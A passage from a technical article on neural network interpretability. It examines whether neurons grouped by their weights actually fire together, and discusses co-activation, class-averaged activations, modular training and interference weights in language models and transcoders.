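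The results of a fourth selection method are also hard to explain by joint firing alone. Zhang and colleagues represented each group by the average of its weight vectors, and with this method weight groups did worse than random groups on SST-2 (86.7 against 90.3) and MNLI (66.3 against 75.9), but better on RACE.

### Counting the firing neurons in the chosen groups

A direct test would leave out the task. For each input in a fresh set, a researcher would record which neurons fire, let the ideal selector choose a fixed number of groups, and calculate the share of firing neurons that those groups contain. The inputs should be fresh because the partition fits co-activation groups to the training examples. The comparison should include ordinary random groups and random groups of neurons that fire about equally often, so that a group gets no credit when neurons that fire often happen to fire together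 by chance.

Zhang and colleagues report that few edges of the co-activation graph run between groups, with a ratio below 0.001 in every decoder layer of T5-Large. But they give this ratio only for the groups made from that graph. Reporting it for the groups made from weights too would have shown how much joint firing the weights capture.

*Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023) comes closer to the direct test. It groups neurons by their incoming weights and scores each group by the dot product of its average weight vector with the input. In BERT-Large, another language model, the groups chosen to run contained about 43% of the active neurons, and the remaining groups contained about 57%. An equal number of the lowest-scoring groups contained only about 12%. Because this is less than the 57% in all the remaining groups, the model must have run fewer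 than half of the groups, probably 16 of 64.

A quarter of the neurons would then cover 43% of the active ones, clearly more than the 25% expected from choosing groups blindly. But this improvement may come from the selector rather than the grouping. A group's score is the average of its neurons' sums before the activation function, so even among random groups, those with high scores would contain more active neurons than average. Qiu and colleagues don't report this figure for random groups.

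They also plotted the activity of one layer before and after sorting its neurons by weight group. The plot looked random before sorting and showed clear blocks of activity afterwards. The sorting used only weights, so the blocks didn't come from selecting neurons for similar activity. This is the best sign in these studies that weight groups have related activity, but it relies on how a plot looks, and a group of neurons that are all active on most inputs would also look like a block.

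### Gated layers have two sets of incoming weights

Most current language models use a different feed-forward layer, in which each neuron has a *gate*:

F(x) = (Swish(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down.

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Swish is a smooth version of the ReLU that maps very negative numbers close to zero, but not exactly to zero. Each neuron now has two incoming weight vectors, one in W_gate and one in W_up, so two neurons can have similar weights in one matrix and different weights in the other.

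Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, cluster the gate weights and divide the other two matrices to match. This is the natural choice for predicting firing. In most of their experiments they replace the smooth activation function with a ReLU, so a neuron can fire only when the product of its gate weights and the input is positive. The up weights affect the size and sign of its activity. Two neurons with the same gate weights and opposite up weights are active on the same inputs, but with opposite signs.

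Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, answered 68.4% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. With half of the computation, the method from Szatkowski and colleagues retained 94% of that accuracy, and MoEfication retained 75%. They attribute MoEfication's trouble with this model to a few extremely large activations, which prevent its selector from learning reliably. So accuracy can change by about 13 percentage points for reasons that have little to do with which neurons share a group.

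Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-MoE*, clustered the up weights of Llama-2 7B instead and then trained the divided model further. Of the four grouping methods they tried, random grouping worked best. Grouping by weights did so much worse that they stopped training that model after 15 billion tokens. They suspect that non-random groups make training harder because the selector is learning at the same time. The result is weak evidence about joint firing, since up weights don't determine when a gate opens and further training can change which neurons fire together.

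There is also some evidence for leaving out the gate weights. *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) regroups neurons within existing mixture-of-experts models, and its results improved slightly when it compared only the up and down weights. But it aims to group neurons that transform their input in similar ways, and when the neurons are active may matter less for that goal.

### Whether weight groups specialise

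A group of neurons with similar weights could specialise in a kind of input without all of its neurons firing on the same examples. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, looked for this specialisation in the image model ViT and the language model Mistral 7B. They divided each layer's neurons into 96 or 128 groups by their incoming weights. For each class of images or type of text, they selected relevant neurons by comparing each neuron's average activity on those inputs with its average on a broader dataset.

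Pochinkov and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons were concentrated in a few groups. They sorted the groups by how many selected neurons each contained and calculated a score from the running total. The score is 0.5 if the neurons are spread evenly and close to 1 if they are all in one group. Some groups get more selected neurons than others by chance, which raises the score above 0.5, so they compared the trained models with randomly initialized ones.

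The selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained models. Weight groups matched classes best in the early layers of ViT, and in Mistral the match was weaker in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the weaker match as a limit on how well "co-activation similarity" predicts class, but they formed the groups from weights and didn't measure co-activation. Their result suggests that neurons with similar incoming weights often prefer the same kind of input. Two such neurons could both be more active on legal text, for example, but respond to different words in it.

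### Recent conversions based on activity

Pei and colleagues make the most direct comparison of weight-based and activation-based grouping in a more recent language model. They converted Llama-2 7B to skip a quarter of its feed-forward neurons and tested it on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. With the same kind of selector, two versions that grouped neurons by weights scored 37.3 and 39.2, and the version that grouped them by activity scored 44.0.

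But only the activity version had groups that always run. It put the neurons that fired most often into three such groups, and chose three of the other five groups for each token. The gap of about 5 to 7 points could therefore come from always running those neurons. A test of grouping alone would use the same permanent groups in every version and divide only the remaining neurons by weights or by activity.

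Their measure of activity is also a doubtful guide to joint firing. It counts a neuron as active on a token only if the neuron is among the ten most strongly active in its layer. The distance between two neurons is then based on the number of tokens on which one is active and the other isn't. Two neurons that are each active on three tokens, but never on the same one, differ on six tokens, while two that are each active on 100 tokens and share 90 of them differ on 20. The measure therefore puts the first pair closer together, even though only the second pair fires together.

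*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that clustering whole groups of neurons in mixture-of-experts models works substantially better by output than by weights. That comparison concerns how similar the groups' outputs are, so it doesn't show which neurons fire together either.

In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) group the neurons of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B by activity alone. They record each neuron's average gate activity on five examples from each of 42 tasks, put the most active neurons into a permanent group, and cluster the rest by these averages. On Llama3-8B with a quarter of the neurons skipped, their method averaged 60.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for the method of Pei and colleagues. Both methods use activity, so this comparison doesn't show how well grouping by weights works. Because the activity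 is averaged over all the tokens in an example, two neurons can have the same averages without ever being active on the same token.

ExpertWeaver uses weights to choose which groups of neurons to run. It averages the gate weights of each group's neurons and multiplies the result by the input. This always gives the average of the neurons' gate sums, however different their weights are, so the calculation doesn't require neurons with similar activity to have similar weights.

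Zhao and colleagues also found that neurons in the early and late layers tended to be active across all tasks, while many in the middle layers were highly specialised. In Mistral, weight groups matched particular kinds of text least well in the middle layers. Although the models and measures differ, the two results together suggest that weights may predict activity less well in the layers where neurons are most specialised.

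## What class-averaged activations show about a cluster

Pochinkov and colleagues compared neurons' average activity on different kinds of input, and Zhao and colleagues averaged activity over all the tokens in an example. In an image classifier, the natural way to group images is by label, so a unit's *class-averaged activation* is its mean activation over all images with the same label. These averages show which classes a cluster responds to, but not whether its units respond to the same images.

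### From activations to a table

The calculation takes five steps:

1. Run the network on a labelled test set and record each unit's activation on every image. A convolutional channel has a value at each position in the image, so average over positions first.
2. Average each unit's activations over the images in each class.
3. Divide these class averages by the unit's mean across classes, so that strongly active units don't swamp the others.
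4. Average the results over all units in the cluster.
5. Do the same for many random groups with the same number of units from the same layer.

The result is a table of clusters by classes. Here is an invented example for a network that recognizes three digits:

| Group | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Cluster 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Middle 95% of random groups | 0.8–1.2 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.8–1.2 |

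Cluster 1 is unusually active on 3s and 5s and unusually quiet on 7s, so its units may respond to something that 3 and 5 share, such as the curve at the bottom. Cluster 2 shows no such difference. Its units may respond equally to all three digits, or different units may respond more to different digits, so that the differences cancel out.

The random groups are needed because a whole layer may respond more to some classes than to others. Even so, a large table will contain some false positives. With 16 clusters and ten classes, about eight of the 160 entries should fall outside the 95% range by chance.

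A cluster's average can also hide one dominant unit. Suppose a cluster has ten units and the network has ten classes. A unit that fires only on 3s has a normalised average of 10 for that class. If the other nine units respond equally to all classes on average, the cluster's average for 3s is 1.9. It would also be 1.9 if each of the ten units had a normalised average of 1.9 for 3s. The median over units distinguishes the two cases, because it is 1 in the first and 1.9 in the second.

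Even for a single unit, a high class average can be misleading. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, on 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. One of their measures of class preference is

(μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other),

where μ_A is the unit's mean activation on class A and μ_other is its mean on all other images. One unit scored 0.92 for monarch butterflies, so its average activation was about 24 times as high on them as on other images. But it was silent on 72 of the 1,241 butterflies, and it fired on about 17% of all the photographs. Because butterflies are so rare in the collection, more than 99% of the images that activated this "butterfly" unit showed something else. Two units with this profile could fire together mostly on pictures without a butterfly.

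### What the averages leave out

The law of total covariance shows exactly what is missing from the table. For the activations a₁ and a₂ of two units,

Cov(a₁, a₂) = (average covariance within classes) + (covariance of the class averages),

with each class weighted by its share of the images. The second term can be calculated from the units' class averages. The first can't, because averaging removes all differences between images of the same class.

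Two units can have identical class-averaged activations and never fire together. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. In class A, unit 1 fires on half of the images and unit 2 fires on the other half. Neither fires in class B. Both units then have an average activation of 0.5 in class A and 0 in class B.

Each unit's overall mean is 0.25, and its class average is 0.25 above that in class A and 0.25 below it in class B, so the covariance of the class averages is 0.25² = 0.0625. Within class A, one unit is always 0.5 above its class average while the other is 0.5 below, which gives a covariance of −0.25. Within class B the covariance is zero, so the average within-class covariance is −0.125. The total covariance is 0.0625 − 0.125 = −0.0625.

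The next table compares this pair with two others that have the same class averages.

| Firing in class A | Joint firing rate, both classes | Between-class part | Within-class part | Total covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | +0.0625 | −0.125 | −0.0625 | −0.33 |
| Independently | 0.125 | +0.0625 | 0 | +0.0625 | 0.33 |
| Always together | 0.25 | +0.0625 | +0.125 | +0.1875 | 1 |

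Such differences are more limited when units fire on nearly all of a class or on none of it. If two units each fire on 95% of the images in a class, they must fire together on at least 90%. This argument needs firing rates rather than average activations, so recording both is useful. A ReLU unit with a class average of exactly zero never fires on that class. Two units that have no active class in common therefore never fire together on the test set.

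Many units can be silent for a whole class. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained ReLU networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on four image datasets. By the end of training, 24–56% of the units in the last hidden layer, depending on the dataset, were silent on the training images of a typical class. On the three datasets with ten classes, 51–79% of the units were silent for some classes and active for others.

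### Layers where the averages say most

In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) call a layer's between-class covariance signal and its within-class covariance noise. Late in training, the noise in a classifier's last layers often shrinks towards zero, so that all images of a class produce nearly the same activations. This is called *neural collapse*. In a fully collapsed layer, the class averages account for almost all the covariance between units.

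Parker, Onal and colleagues found some neural collapse in most hidden layers of a range of classifiers, usually more in deeper layers (*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, 2023). Class averages should therefore leave out the most variation within each class in early layers.

Units can be strongly correlated within a class even when their activations hardly vary, because Pearson's correlation divides by the amount of variation. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto calculated the correlations between units separately for each class. As the last hidden layer collapsed, the differences between the classes' correlation patterns became 1.6 to 12 times as large as before training, although silent units inflated these figures.

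The patterns also became less reliable. The difference between the patterns for two random halves of a class's images grew from 1–11% of the difference between classes to 26–72%. In a collapsed layer, a within-class correlation should therefore be read alongside the covariance, which shows whether activations vary enough for the correlation to matter.

### Shuffling within each class

We can test whether two units fire together more than their classes explain by shuffling each unit's activations within each class. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* (Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues, 2009) describes this procedure for brain recordings in which an animal or person receives the same stimulus many times. The responses to one stimulus are randomly reordered, separately for each recorded signal. This preserves how often each signal takes each value but removes any tendency for two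 signals to vary together.

In a classifier, the class takes the place of the stimulus. Within each class, we shuffle each unit's activations among the images and count how often the units fire together. Repeating this many times gives the range of counts we would expect if the units shared only their class preferences.

Suppose class A has 100 images. After shuffling, the two units in each of the three pairs above fire together on about 25 images, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The actual counts are 0 for the first pair, about 25 for the second and 50 for the third. Comparing the actual counts with the shuffled ones therefore distinguishes pairs that have identical class averages.

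Neuroscientists call covariation within a stimulus "noise correlation". Magri and colleagues consider this name potentially misleading because the covariation can reflect interesting effects. The name fits a classifier even less well, because a trained network normally gives the same activations every time it processes the same image, so any covariation within a class must come from differences between images. If two units are active together more often than in the shuffled data, they share something more specific than the label, such as a response to the crossbar on some 7s.

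In the artificial task from Fischer and colleagues, the units reading the two coordinates fire together far more often in the first class than after shuffling, and far less often in the second. These differences would cancel out in an average over the classes, so it is best to look at the result for each class first.

We can average the activations of a cluster's units on each image and measure how much this average varies within a class. If n units have equal variances and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is about 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if we shuffled each unit's activations separately among the images in the class. For 32 units with an average correlation of 0.1, the variance is about 4.1 times as large. We still need to compare the cluster with random groups from the same layer, because their units may also vary together.

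### A graph of neurons and classes

Correlating activations image by image keeps the detail that averaging removes. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* to build a *co-activation graph*, whose nodes are neurons from every layer and the network's class outputs. They ran each network on test images and calculated Spearman's correlation between every pair of nodes. They kept only correlations above 0.3 as edges, so neurons that tend to be active on different images have no edge between them.

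They applied this to small convolutional networks for digits and clothes, and to MobileNetV2, a larger network that classified 94.43% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The MobileNetV2 graph had 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, or about 2% of all possible pairs. A standard algorithm for finding densely linked groups put the class outputs into three of them:

- deer, dog and horse
- frog, bird and cat
- airplane, ship, truck and automobile.

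Ten runs gave the same groups, and a setting that favours larger groups merged the two groups of animals. In the clothing network, the algorithm put shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats in one group and shoes and bags in another.

These results are unlikely to be due to chance. If we divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random into groups of three, three and four, the group of four would consist of the four vehicles once in 210 times on average. But the groups might reflect similarities between the class scores, which are also nodes in the graph. If the scores for truck and automobile often rise together, the algorithm may group them regardless of what the hidden neurons do.

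The graph also mixes the two parts of the covariance. In the table of three pairs, the units that fire independently within class A have a correlation of 0.33, just enough for an edge, although they share nothing beyond their preference for that class. The units that never fire together have a correlation of −0.33 and get no edge. So an edge is better evidence of joint activity than matching class averages, but only a within-class shuffle would show whether the label explains the edge. In convolutional layers, Horta and colleagues average each channel over the whole image, so two channels can have a high correlation even if they respond to different parts of it.

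One test of whether the graph identifies important neurons was to remove neurons one at a time in order of *PageRank*, a score that is high for nodes with strong links to other high-scoring nodes. On all three datasets, accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring neurons were removed first and stayed stable for longer when the lowest-scoring were removed first. Ranking neurons by the sum of their edge weights gave inconsistent results, and on the clothing images, removing neurons with low sums lowered accuracy more than removing those with high sums. Since PageRank ranks neurons from the whole network together, it may partly identify important layers rather than important neurons within them.

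### Networks trained to have clusters

Another way to relate clusters to classes is to switch clusters on or off and measure accuracy for each class. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) and *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) use this method on networks trained to have separate clusters.

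They first looked for clusters in ordinary trained networks, using a version of the spectral clustering method from Filan and colleagues. Each cluster contains some of a layer's input units and some of its output units. The 2025 version measures *clusterability* as

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

With k equal clusters and randomly placed weights, C is about 1/k. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with two clusters, C was about 0.6. The table shows the results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, before and after fine-tuning for clusterability.

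| Clusters | Random (1/k) | Ordinary model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that clusters found from weights in ordinary networks are too entangled to study separately. Their figures only partly support this, because the 1/k baseline assumes that the clusters are equal in size. If one of two clusters held 72% of the input and output units, randomly placed weights would give a C of 0.60, not the baseline's 0.50.

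The clustering algorithm as printed may also underestimate C. It groups the input units and output units separately and has no step that matches the two sets of groups. If two clusters were perfectly separate but their output groups were swapped, C would be zero. Mismatched groups could explain why some scores are slightly below the random baseline.

To make the clusters clearer, the researchers added a term to the training loss that rewards a high C. In 2024, they trained each network normally for one epoch (a full pass through the data), grouped its units into clusters based on their weights, and trained it for ten more epochs with the extra term. This gave a C of 0.99. In 2025, they assigned units arbitrarily to clusters of equal size, because starting from better clusters made no lasting difference. Training then fitted the weights to those clusters.

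The CIFAR-10 network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers of 64 units, and four clusters. The researchers switched a cluster on by setting the activations of all the other clusters to zero, and off by setting only its own activations to zero. One cluster was enough by itself to recognize deer, and the network could not recognize them without it. Another cluster had the same role for trucks. A third recognized ships and also helped with airplanes and birds.

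By comparison, few of the spectral clusters that Hod and colleagues found in ordinary classifiers were tied to particular classes. After pruning, the circuits for individual classes in an ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the network with trained clusters.

The CIFAR-10 network reached more than 95% accuracy on every class. A network with one convolutional layer could hardly reach that accuracy on new images, so these figures probably come from training images. The clusters might look less specialised on a test set.

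Accuracy per class is also an average over images. The "deer" cluster could contain some units that fire on deer in grass and others that fire on deer in snow. Switching the cluster off would lower accuracy on both kinds of image, even if the two sets of units never fired together. Applying the within-class shuffle to the deer images would test whether they do.

*Mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, keeps more of the detail. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* uses it to compare an image's class with the module, or cluster, that the network selects for that image. Each image counts once, so a few very strong activations can't make a module appear to prefer a class. But the network selects a module based on its activity as a whole, so this measure doesn't show which units within the module fire together.

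The clusters were less specialised in GPT-2 Small, which Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia text in 2025. They took examples that the full model got right and tested them with only one of four clusters switched on at a time. For about 30% of the examples, no single cluster in the ordinary model was enough to get the right answer, compared with about 1% in the model trained for clusterability. But for many examples in the model trained for clusterability, any one of three clusters was enough. This suggests that the clusters were interchangeable, or that the attention layers, which stayed on, were mostly responsible for the right answers. Switching off all four clusters at once would help distinguish these explanations.

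### What replaces classes in language models

Language models predict the next token, so their inputs don't come with a small set of labels. Researchers group them by task, subject, language or type of document. *SelectInfer* (2026) divides the prompts for each task into ten sets of ten and finds the 40% of neurons that are most active on each set. The overlap was 58.6–69.5% between sets from the same task and 24–26% between tasks.

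*SelectInfer* takes the overlap between tasks as a sign that they share some neurons. But if overlap means the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, two random selections of 40% of the neurons would overlap by 25%, so the overlap between tasks is what chance would produce.

The choice of labels can also mix up different influences, such as subject and format. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares the neurons selected for different samples in six models, at four selection sizes. In all 24 combinations of model and size, samples from the same subject area shared more neurons than samples from different areas. The same was true of samples in the same format, either multiple-choice questions or free text. If all the legal inputs in a dataset were multiple-choice questions, a cluster that responds to the format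 could look like a cluster for law.

Unequal amounts of text are another problem, because a neuron with no preference will still have most of its strongest activations in the most common type of document. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) corrects for this in the Pythia models by dividing each document type's share of the strongest activations by that type's share of the tokens. It studies neurons that have counterparts in other models and finds that their strongest activations are more concentrated in specialised text, such as code and mathematics, in larger models.

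A neuron that is more active on one kind of text isn't necessarily needed to process it. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes conflicting results for neurons selected for being more active on text in one language. In one study, switching them off harmed the model's performance in that language, while another found almost no language-specific effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead selects neurons for each task by attribution.

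Document labels are usually coarser than image classes, since each document contains many different tokens. Two neurons that both respond to "plaintiff" would fire together far more often than if their activations were shuffled among all the tokens in legal documents, but the shared word could explain this. Shuffling only among occurrences of the same token would show whether the neurons also respond to the same contexts.

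Researchers can also compare activations token by token, without labels. NeuroX, a toolkit for analysing neurons, clusters them by the correlation of their activations over tokens. Its documentation describes the neurons in a cluster as firing similarly on similar inputs, but NeuroX uses the absolute value of the correlation by default, so it also groups neurons when one tends to be more active as the other is less active.

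*Emergent Specialization* (2025) measures how many independent patterns of activity a group of neurons has. In five language models, groups of 50 neurons that influence the prediction of rare tokens had fewer independent patterns than random groups. This shows that the neurons' activities are related, but not necessarily that the neurons are active together, because strong negative correlations would also reduce the number of patterns.

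## Large weights between features that are never active together

A large weight can link two learned features in a language model even if no token among millions activates both. This can happen because a model has far more features than dimensions, so the useful links create unwanted ones. Researchers have studied these unwanted links in toy networks, where the useful links are known in advance, and in language models, where they have to rely on activations or on removing links one at a time.

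### Three features in two dimensions

A hidden state of 256 numbers has only 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model may use thousands or millions of features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls it *superposition* when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the paper's toy networks, this happened when the features were rarely active.

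Suppose a network has to pass three features through a hidden state of only two numbers. Each feature adds its activity along one of three directions, 120° apart, and a later unit for each feature reads along the same direction. The dot product of a feature's direction and a later unit's direction is their connection weight, or *virtual weight*:

| | To unit 1 | To unit 2 | To unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
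| From feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The network needs only the three weights of 1. Different directions would change the other six weights but couldn't make them all zero, because if they were all zero, the table would have rank 3, and a table of weights that passes through two numbers has rank 2 at most.

If feature 1 is active alone, with an activity of 1, the three units' sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, so the output is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the outputs for both features are half their correct values. The weight of −0.5 between them causes an error only when they are active together, but its size doesn't depend on how often that happens.

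A positive unwanted weight, by contrast, makes an active feature partly activate another feature's unit, even if that other feature is absent, unless a negative bias keeps the unit at zero. For example, when Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature absent from 90% of inputs, the features' directions formed a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, which gives a virtual weight of 0.31.

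### A toy model with known links

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a larger network of this kind with 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, and 20 dimensions. The network had to reproduce its input x as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W compresses the 100 features into 20 numbers. The matrix WᵀW contains 10,000 virtual weights. An uncompressed network would need only the 100 that link each feature to itself.

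*Interference weights* can be defined in two ways. One is to compare each virtual weight with the ideal weight for the task and count the difference as interference. The other is to remove one virtual weight at a time and count it as interference if the loss stays the same or falls.

Olah and colleagues also trained a second copy from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. This comparison is possible because feature 5 means the same thing in every copy, unlike hidden unit 5 in the networks Meurs trained.

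Useful weights stood out by their size in this network, but not in a harder version with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The harder version had to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A contains random links between features and v is a constant. The features are divided into eight blocks of 16, and A contains only about a tenth of the possible links within each block, so about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights correspond to real links. Many interference weights were as large as useful ones, so no size cutoff could separate them.

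### Features that exclude each other

The features in these two experiments were active independently of one another. In another variant, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two randomly chosen features from one set, so features from different sets were never active together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and included very large negative values.

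The ReLU is a likely explanation. Two features that never occur together can share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, with a virtual weight of −1 between them. When one is active, the other's sum is negative and the ReLU sets its output to zero, so the network reproduces both features perfectly. The same weight between two features that occur together would make them cancel out.

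A large negative weight may mean that two features exclude each other. Whether the weight counts as interference depends on whether removing it changes the loss. It could be useful by cancelling unwanted positive input from other features. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as very preliminary and ask readers to treat them like experiments shared at a lab meeting.

Features that tend to occur together can produce the opposite pattern. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network with a small hidden layer, or one trained with a penalty on large weights, can arrange correlated features so that they reinforce each other. In the simplest case, the dot product of two features' directions reflects their correlation. These weights carry information about joint activity, but interpreting a weight requires knowing which arrangement the network learned.

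### Overlap that is never used

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, separate overlap from use in a trained language model. They study sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a model's hidden state as a sum of a few active features. For features i and j, they define *effective interference* as

I = ρ × π × M.

Here ρ is the dot product of the two features' outgoing directions, π is their joint firing rate, and M is the average product of their activations when both fire. They call a large overlap between features that almost never fire together *unrealized*.

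Most pairs of features can interact only rarely, because few tokens activate both. The main autoencoders had 16,384 features, about 40 of which were active on each token of text given to Pythia-160M. If all the features were used equally and independently, a given pair would be active together on about six tokens in a million.

During training, the overall overlap between features increased, while effective interference fell from its peak. Costa and Tolooshams attribute this to the training updates. In a simplified autoencoder that must read and write each feature along the same direction, an update made while two features are active tends to make their directions more nearly perpendicular. Updates don't directly push apart the directions of features that are never active together.

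In the most restricted autoencoders, the feature pairs with the most joint activity had overlaps near zero or below. When the autoencoders could use different directions for reading and writing, such pairs tended to have positive overlaps. This may help explain why *The Geometry of Concepts* found that features with similar outgoing directions tend to fire together. The same comparison in a differently designed autoencoder could give a weaker or opposite result.

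### Unused links in an 18-layer model

Overlap within one layer concerns features that write in similar directions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, examined links from earlier to later features in language models from Anthropic. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read the hidden state at one layer and contribute to the outputs of that layer's feed-forward part and all later ones. The virtual weight from source feature s to target feature t is

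V = (sum of s's outgoing vectors in the layers before t) · (t's incoming vector).

This weight covers only the direct route, in which t reads what s added at the same position in the text. Information can also pass from s to t through attention or other features.

For one feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. To see whether this was common, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from an 18-layer research model, all active on addition problems. They computed every virtual weight to and from these features and checked which pairs were ever active together across about 150 million tokens.

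Even among the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, but Ameisen and colleagues present it as evidence about the 18-layer model.

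Large negative weights were also often unused, but this is less surprising. If the source strongly suppresses the target, the weight itself may be why the two are never active together. A positive weight can't have that effect. Still, Ameisen and colleagues treat the unused positive weights as only suggestive, because the features might be active together on tokens outside the sample.

The weights were easier to understand when the researchers considered only features active on the same kind of problem. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they kept features that were active on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the remaining weights made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had positive weights to features for sums ending in 5.

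### Two corrections that use activations

The other approach is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features are active in the data. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA) is

ERA = V × E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)],

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target, E is the average over tokens, and the last factor is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. The *target-weighted* form (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

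TWERA = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ].

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation, over the tokens that activate the target. The table applies both formulas to invented features whose activation is 2 whenever they fire.

| Pair | Virtual weight | Source fires | Target fires | Both fire | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 5 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
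| Often together | 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Rare target | 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Source always active | 0.5 | 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Source silences target | −5 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the large weight between features that are never active together, but they also remove the last link, which may be why the target stays inactive. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. ERA gives the rare target a low score even though it never fires without the source, while TWERA doesn't lower the score for rarity.

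Neither correction accounts for co-activation by chance, so the source that is always active has the highest ERA in the table and ties for the highest TWERA. The co-activation score in *MoEfication* doesn't account for chance either.

Sorting by TWERA made the game feature's strongest links much easier to interpret. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the activations determined much of the new ranking. Joint activity is already part of the TWERA score, so a high score can't show that a weight predicts joint activity.

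*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests both corrections on a close copy of the 128-feature toy model, with the matrix that compresses the features kept fixed during training. It also tests ranking links by the size of their virtual weight and, separately, by how often their two ends are active together. All four methods were much worse at finding useful links than methods that calculate or learn how much each weight affects the output. This may be a hard test for the activation-based scores, because each input feature is active on a random 30% of examples, so many unconnected pairs are active together by chance.

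The same experiment confirms that interference weights can be harmful as a group. When the researchers kept only the weights that the learned method ranked highest and set the rest to zero, the loss fell below that of the full network.

### Every virtual weight in a tiny language model

Turner and colleagues looked for interference in a one-layer transformer small enough to examine in full. It has a hidden state of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and they trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They replaced its feed-forward neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added a separate correction to restore the part of the neurons' output that the transcoder missed.

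They then wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, text positions, features and outputs, including those that pass through the four attention heads. This turned 2.9 million stored parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, because every pair gets its own weight, while in the original model all pairs share the same 256 dimensions.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of these weights. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

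effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the source's activity and p is the probability that the model gives to the output token. The average plays a similar role to joint activity. It is large only if the source is active on tokens where the model considers the output plausible but not certain.

*Helpfulness* is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For a weight that leads to an output token, the change at one position is

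log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(the output token is correct).

If w is positive, the first term is negative, because the weight takes probability away from all other tokens. The second term is positive when the output token is correct. So a positive weight to a token that is never correct after its source can only do harm.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The model has a large weight between two features that are never active together. Its training text includes academic titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

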